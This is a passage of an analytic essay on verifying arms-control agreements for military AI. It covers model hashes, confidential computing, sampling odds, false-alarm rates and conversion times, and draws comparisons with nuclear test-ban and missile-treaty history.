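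The first check is whether the model's hash matches the one in the data centre's records. Without this check, the owner could submit a harmless model and keep using another. The tests then run, and both sides learn only whether the model complies. Afterwards they can wipe the computers' memory.

Some questions may need human judgement, but examiners cannot be made to forget what they see. Harack and colleagues suggest that examiners could agree not to work for governments or major AI companies for some years. At the extreme, they might live in isolation for years, though the report considers this unworkable in most cases. Microsoft and Huawei set a milder precedent by letting governments study their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But those companies wanted to sell their software to the governments inspecting it, and a military has no such incentive to open its systems to a rival.

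### What the files would reveal about military purpose

A shipping company and an army could both use a model that plans deliveries. If inspectors could see everything about the model, some files would show what it can do and others would show how people use it.

| Evidence | About capability | About use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Subjects the model has probably learned | Little |
| Fine-tuning records | Tasks the developer wanted it to do better | The use the developer had in mind |
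| Test results | Tasks it can do | Little |
| System instructions | Little | The job its operator has given it |
| User accounts | Nothing | Who uses it, but not for what |
| Questions and answers | Some things it can do | What people used it for on the inspected machines |

The training data would probably include maps, timetables and port records, which are useful to both civilian and military customers. Harack and colleagues note that a model may acquire dangerous abilities from unobjectionable material, so removing military data would not guarantee a harmless model. But if the fine-tuning data consisted of tables showing how fast artillery units use up shells, examiners would have little doubt that the developer had military aims.

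A model that does well on tests of planning an army's supplies may have learned this from commercial examples, so the result doesn't prove that it was trained for military use. A developer's choice of tests doesn't prove its aims either, because companies also test models for dangerous abilities in order to restrict them.

System instructions are the text that an operator puts in front of every user's question. An instruction such as "Help brigade supply officers plan ammunition deliveries" would be strong evidence of military use. But an operator can replace this text in seconds, so examiners would need the traffic record to see which instructions the model received.

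Harack and colleagues propose that the operator file an "inference plan" before putting a model into service. The plan could identify the model and the machines it runs on, list the permitted topics and set rules for each class of user. Examiners could then check the system instructions and a sample of real exchanges against the plan.

User accounts would show that a defence ministry was a customer, but not whether its staff were planning an offensive or handling routine purchases. Harack and colleagues give an example from computer security, where a hired tester and a criminal may ask the same question. Only the context differs, so no rule about how developers train a model can allow one and stop the other.

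The questions and answers are the best evidence of use, and also the most secret. Random samples would work well if military use were common, but badly if it were rare. If one exchange in 100,000 were military, the 3,200 checks that worked so well on false records would have only about a 3% chance of finding one:

1 − 0.99999^3,200 ≈ 0.03

To enforce a ban on rare uses, software would have to screen nearly every exchange between users and a model. That would be expensive, and users would reasonably see it as surveillance.

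All of this evidence also covers only the machines that examiners can inspect. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to research that Ansari cites. For the large run in the earlier example, that is less than 830,000 chip-hours, or about five weeks on 1,000 chips. Satellites cannot reliably identify a site that small. Harack and colleagues accept that rules on fine-tuning probably require strict control over every copy of the weights. Examiners might confirm that nobody had used a model for military work in a particular data centre, but they could not rule out that an army had a copy.

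Weapons are the hardest case. Inspectors could check that a drone's computer is too weak for full autonomy, or that the AI has no connection to the trigger. Either check could expose other details of the weapon, and the owner could change the software after the inspectors left. Battlefield wreckage might later reveal such a change. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work.

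### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Vaynman and Volpe expected states to keep inspectors away from their AI code. The designs above try to avoid that problem by giving inspectors hashes and yes-or-no answers instead of code, a compromise similar to START I's rules on telemetry.

Harack and colleagues suggest other ways to limit the exposure. Governments could keep AI data centres away from other secret sites, so that a visit reveals less. They could also agree to check records only after a delay, when the information is less sensitive, though this would also delay the detection of any violation.

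For armies, the report suggests data centres in shipping containers, though it calls the idea highly speculative. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, and the army would move it to a secret location, where it would keep reporting over the network. This would protect the chips from attack while letting the other side check their computations. If chips broke, the army would have to bring the container back for repairs and another inspection.

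Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal sensitive information. Suppose a rival's secret test requires the model to identify sonar recordings of one of the rival's submarines. The rival would learn from a correct answer that the navy had been studying that submarine. The owner could not discover the problem by reading the testing software beforehand, because the recordings would be hidden. Harack and colleagues propose examining the tests under the same confidential conditions, but the owner would then have to trust that examination. The parties could also limit the number of tests, although they would then find fewer violations.

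Confidential computing may not withstand attacks by a government either. Chip companies designed it mainly for cloud services, where attackers cannot usually examine the chip in a laboratory. Ansari reports that the security features on Nvidia's H100 do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack, and that confidential computing did not yet work across many AI chips at once, which a large training run would need, although Nvidia planned to extend it. Guards from both sides could watch the hardware in a neutral data centre, but in the owner's data centre inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and regular visits.

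### Why a hash is not like a neutron reading

Neutron measurements helped INF inspectors distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. Model weights have no comparable emissions, so inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a file is used to guide missiles or book hotels.

A hash can make up for part of this. Once examiners have approved a model, its hash identifies it wherever it runs on monitored chips, and the agreement could forbid running anything else on those chips. But a hash is more like a serial number than a neutron reading, because examiners can't tell from it what the model does. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so every update would need a new examination, which would be very slow for companies that update their models every few weeks.

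A neutron detector could also reveal that an owner had put the wrong missile in a canister. A hash can reveal the wrong model on a monitored chip, but inspectors can't check a copy on an undeclared chip. Even the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, one of the strictest proposed, would let an owner keep eight H200s outside monitored sites, which is just about enough to run the trillion-weight model described earlier.

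## Judging ambiguous evidence in time to act

Inspectors can't rule out a copy of a model on an undeclared chip, so governments will have to judge compliance on incomplete evidence, and do it in time to act. The usual standard, as Podvig explains it, is that the parties can detect a significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefits. An agreement can meet this standard even if small violations go unnoticed. But governments have to decide how large a violation must be to count as significant, and be willing to respond to one that is.

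Nuclear safeguards come closest to putting numbers on how quickly violations must be detected. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount a first bomb might require. It bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The deadline is one month for plutonium already separated from spent fuel and three months for plutonium still in the fuel. A state might need only seven to ten days to convert plutonium metal, so even detection within a month would sometimes come too late.

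### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed figures of this kind when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The two governments argued for years over how many visits to allow.

Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, against an American proposal of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, by the American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963), describes a formula of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had counted no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists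 thought there were more, and Dean would have wanted up to 20 inspections.

By November 1962 better detection had brought Dean's figure down to between eight and ten. Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, would accept only two or three. He later said that Dean had once offered three, which Dean denied. In February 1963 the United States came down to seven.

The value of those extra inspections depends on how much secret testing a government is willing to miss. Suppose 60 unidentified events occur in a year, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

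| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site if one event is a test | Chance of visiting at least one site if ten are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 43% |
| 7 | 12% | 74% |
| 12 | 20% | 91% |

Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious events, though they might visit the right place and find nothing. If a single secret test is a significant violation, neither three nor seven inspections offer much protection. If only a series of ten tests matters, seven inspections offer fairly good protection, and three give slightly less than an even chance of detection. Seismologists could estimate the number of unidentified events, but not how many secret tests the United States could tolerate.

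Dean also thought that two or three inspections would really amount to one, because the United States would never want to use its last one in case something worse happened later in the year. But the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, argued that by coming down to only seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that very few were needed. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about the right number.

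The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks reports that Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections on 15 July 1963. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections. They signed it three weeks later, and underground testing stayed legal.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley's other example is cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. The effect was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheater would find the right geology and dig unnoticed, while supporters stressed how hard that would be. Governments would have a similar argument about a limit on training compute. They would have to settle how large a hidden training run inspectors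 must be able to find, with what probability, and how soon.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if violations are rare. One of the power-monitoring classifiers described earlier was right 97% of the time in laboratory tests. Suppose a monitor has that accuracy on both forbidden training and permitted work, and 1% of the recordings it checks show violations. Out of 10,000 recordings, it would correctly flag 97 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 297 of the 9,900 lawful recordings.

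97 / (97 + 297) ≈ 25%

So three alarms in four are false. That share depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of recordings are violations, which is a guess about the other country's behaviour, so two honest governments could disagree sharply about the same alarm. An analyst who assumes 10% should expect 78% of alarms to be real, while one who assumes 0.1% should expect only 3% to be.

Starting assumptions can do even more damage when there is hardly any evidence. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but because it had been good at hiding them, the agencies were not surprised to find no direct proof.

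A different kind of evidence helps a great deal. Suppose inspectors follow up each alarm with a check that is also right 97% of the time but makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons, such as an audit of the site's records. It would confirm about 94 of the 97 real violations and only about 9 of the 297 false alarms:

94 / (94 + 9) ≈ 91%

The price is that inspectors now miss six violations in a hundred instead of three, if they act only when both checks agree.

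If the two checks tend to be wrong for the same reason, the gain is much smaller. A lawful job that fools one power meter would also fool a second meter on another cable. Suppose that half of the false alarms come from jobs that fool both checks. The second check would then confirm about 153 of the 297 false alarms, and only 38% of the doubly confirmed cases would be real:

94 / (94 + 153) ≈ 38%

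Rocket analysts also risk counting related evidence twice. The solid motors and mobile launcher of China's Kuaizhou rocket look like two signs of a missile, but both come from the missile it was based on, so they should count as little more than one sign.

### How long a conversion takes

The time available for this checking depends on how quickly the other side can turn a permitted system into a weapon. To use a launcher as a long-range missile, a country needs a tested re-entry vehicle, military launch equipment and trained crews, and other countries can see most of the work this takes. Conversion times in the documented cases vary widely, though what was measured differs slightly between cases.

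| Case | Start and finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| India's SLV-3 launcher to its Agni missile | First orbit in July 1980, first missile flight in May 1989 | Nearly 9 years |
| Iraq's longer-range Scud, the Al Husayn | First test in August 1987, heavy use from the end of February 1988 | 7 months |
| Llama to ChatBIT, a Chinese military question-answering model | Llama's release in February 2023, research paper in June 2024 | 16 months at most |
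| Project Maven, American software for analysing drone video | Launch in April 2017, use in the field in December 2017 | 8 months |
| Llama 3 to Defense Llama, an American military version | Release in April 2024, announcement in November 2024 | Under 7 months |
| DeepSeek's R1 model to a vehicle shown by the arms maker Norinco | Release in January 2025, display in February 2025 | Weeks |

The Al Husayn is the fastest rocket case because Iraq began with a working missile. Chow allowed two to five years for much longer ranges. The AI figures are mostly upper limits because outsiders don't know when the military work began. The Norinco case is the weakest because the company may have used an older DeepSeek model or exaggerated what the vehicle could do.

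The computing is a tiny part of these delays. ChatBIT's developers reportedly fine-tuned a model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue had 500 tokens and the software went through them three times, that makes 150 million tokens:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

Eight chips at the speed used in earlier examples would finish in about an hour. Collecting the data, testing the result and getting permission to use it on classified networks take much longer. A reasonable guess is that a team that already has the weights and the data needs a few days to a few weeks to make a useful tool for planning or intelligence work. Building a service and having an army test it properly takes several months, and building a model that controls a weapon probably takes longer.

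A government may have time to investigate ambiguous signs that a space launcher is being converted into a missile. If the conversion takes three years and satellites spot a re-entry test after one, analysts and diplomats have two years left. But if an army can adapt an AI model in three weeks and inspectors check the records once a month, it may finish before anyone looks. At that speed, monitoring the conversion itself cannot meet the usual standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

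The warning would have to come from an earlier step. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and the 50,000-chip training run in earlier examples lasts 69 days. If inspectors discovered a forbidden run in its first week, governments would have about two months to stop it. Once the developer has finished and copied the model, detection, in Daley's words, "provides information, not a warning". A model already in lawful civilian use gives no warning at all, so a cautious rival would have to plan as if the army had it.

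A late discovery can still be useful. An army has to learn how to use a new model and needs chips to run it at scale, so a rival that finds out after a month might protect its networks or restrict the supply of chips before the model has made much difference.

### What monitoring gives away

Closer monitoring would shorten the delay, but it would also reveal more about the country being monitored. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of this problem, in which one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. An agreement holds only if the monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating that the first state would rather comply. The monitoring must also not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack or start an arms race.

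If the discount for future gains is left out, the condition that deters secret cheating is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. A successful attempt becomes public at once. S is what the cheater loses if the agreement ends, G is what it gains from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. With invented figures of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the watcher needs to detect at least 22% of attempts if an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and about 63% if that chance is 20%.

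Faster conversion therefore requires much better monitoring. Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Deals can fail when monitoring would also expose other secrets. They compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning the material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants. To check the second, they would have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

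A limit on large training runs resembles the ban on production, and a ban on military fine-tuning resembles the ban on making bombs. Military fine-tuning is quick, hard to tell from civilian work and close to other military secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a ban on it would need more monitoring than states can safely allow.

The historical evidence fits this fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The limits that worked best covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

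The model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for AI. It assumes that monitors sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, unlike the 97% detector above, and that states will punish any cheating they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a rival expects this reluctance, better detection will do little to deter it from cheating.

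### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley extends the trade-off to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a threshold and let the other side monitor it. Inspectors would receive only narrow reports about chip use, but a long series of them might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. AI could combine these reports and records with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. The monitored country would also have to worry about what a future AI system could learn from reports it hands over today.

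Daley expects the fear of spying to reinforce itself. A country with this fear provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first country more fearful. A better monitor can speed up this cycle, so Daley concludes that it can "narrow the space for agreement".

The test-ban talks offer some evidence both for and against this. In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet Union that new measurements had roughly doubled its estimate of how many earthquakes resembled a nuclear explosion of a given size. The news was probably accurate, but it implied more inspections, and the Soviet delegate accused the Americans of inventing an excuse for them. Later research had the opposite effect and helped Dean lower the American figure. Better satellites also made it easier to limit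 missiles in the 1970s, because nobody had to let inspectors in.

So the effect probably depends on whether a better instrument needs the other side's cooperation, and on how much else it reveals. To address this, Daley mainly proposes letting the monitored country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The hashing gateway described earlier is an attempt at this. Daley also suggests joint tests of how well the methods work, with published error ranges, so that opponents can't invent a new technical objection whenever agreement is near. Similar work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests took scientists two decades.

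Daley's argument depends on both countries wanting some warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected a permanent advantage from getting ahead would have no reason to accept monitoring, however well designed.

### Cooperation as evidence

Podvig is more optimistic, because governments can learn from how a country behaves during inspections as well as from what inspectors find. He considers outright violations extremely rare and says that in most disputes the strongest sign of one is a refusal to cooperate fully. A country that answers questions quickly and accepts extra visits gives evidence of good faith, even if its paperwork has mistakes.

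Iraq is a difficult case for this view because its obstruction of inspectors was good evidence of cheating in the early 1990s but misleading by 2002. For several years after the 1991 war, it obstructed inspectors because it was hiding parts of its weapons programmes. Later it had no such weapons but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

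A country's refusal to admit inspectors is informative only if innocent countries rarely refuse. Suppose a country refuses after the earlier alarm, which had a 25% chance of being real. If 60% of violators would refuse but only 5% of innocent countries would, the chance of a violation rises to about 80%. If 40% of innocent countries would refuse, it rises only to 33%.

AI is probably closer to the second case, because even an innocent government has unrelated secrets to protect in its data centres. Podvig's approach would work better if the parties agreed in advance on access that an innocent country could accept, such as a check at a neutral site, because refusing it would be much more suspicious.

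### Showing compliance without a treaty

A state can also offer evidence before anyone accuses it. Patton and Podvig call this "demonstrative verification" in their 2025 study for UNIDIR, *Verification Without a Treaty*. The state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for checking it, and carries out the procedure in a way outsiders can follow with commercial satellites.

In their main example, a country with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100:

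1. It publishes the locations of all 300 silos, and commits itself to a secret list of 200 empty ones by publishing a hash for each.
2. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, picks an entry from the list.
3. The country reveals which silo that is and opens it a day later. It leaves the cover open for satellites to photograph, or streams the opening live beside a painted marker that satellites can find afterwards.

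If the country secretly kept 150 missiles in silos, 50 of the 200 entries would be false. Each draw would have a 25% chance of exposing it, and ten draws over five years would have a 94% chance:

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94

The day's delay may be too long. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a well-prepared crew might empty the silo in time, although satellites might detect the work.

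States have made promises without any such procedure. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each pledged to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did so, because its military planning and purchases are open, but they are less confident about Russia. A display can also fail because the audience won't accept it. In January 2019 Russia invited foreign officers to view a missile that the United States said could fly farther than the INF Treaty allowed. The United States stayed away, arguing that viewing a stationary missile could not establish its range.

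For AI, the easiest thing for a government to demonstrate is that equipment is idle. It could switch off a data centre and let others confirm with heat-sensing satellites that the cooling system has stopped. Or it could put spare chips in a bunker and block the door. Patton and Podvig propose such barriers for stored nuclear weapons, fitted with reflectors so that radar satellites can detect whether anyone has moved the barriers. Neither method could show that a government's army has no copy of a model.

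### Responses while the evidence is unclear

Governments can investigate a suspected violation while keeping the agreement in force. In 1973 the United States noticed the Soviet Union building extra silos of a new design in its missile fields. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the 1972 limit on launchers. Soviet officials said the silos were underground control posts. The two governments discussed them in a private commission set up for such questions, while American intelligence kept watching, and in 1977 the United States accepted the explanation.

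A more serious case began in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The United States publicly called it a violation and later refused to conclude a new arms treaty until the radar was dismantled, but it stayed in the 1972 treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted the violation.

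An AI agreement could match its responses to the strength of the evidence in a similar way.

| Response | When it would be reasonable | What an innocent country would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A private question with a deadline | After any unexplained alarm | Some staff time |
| More records, or a re-run of part of the work | If the answer does not explain the alarm | A little secrecy |
| A visit at short notice | If a different kind of evidence also suggests a violation | More secrecy |
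| A pause in the suspected training run | If the run may be above the limit and is still going | Computing time |
| Suspension of a benefit, such as access to a market | If the country refuses every reasonable check | Trade and goodwill |

Developers can pause a training run and restart it from saved weights with little lost work, an option that has no good equivalent for rockets. Stopping the 50,000-chip run for three days would waste 3.6 million chip-hours, about 4% of its total. If governments demanded a pause after every alarm from the 97% monitor, three in four pauses would interrupt lawful work, compared with fewer than one in ten if they waited for an independent second check.

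Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, including closer inspection and suspended market access. They would also need to set deadlines. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years, and the radar was still unfinished when it ended. But a country that took an extra month to answer each question could finish a 69-day training run before answering the third.
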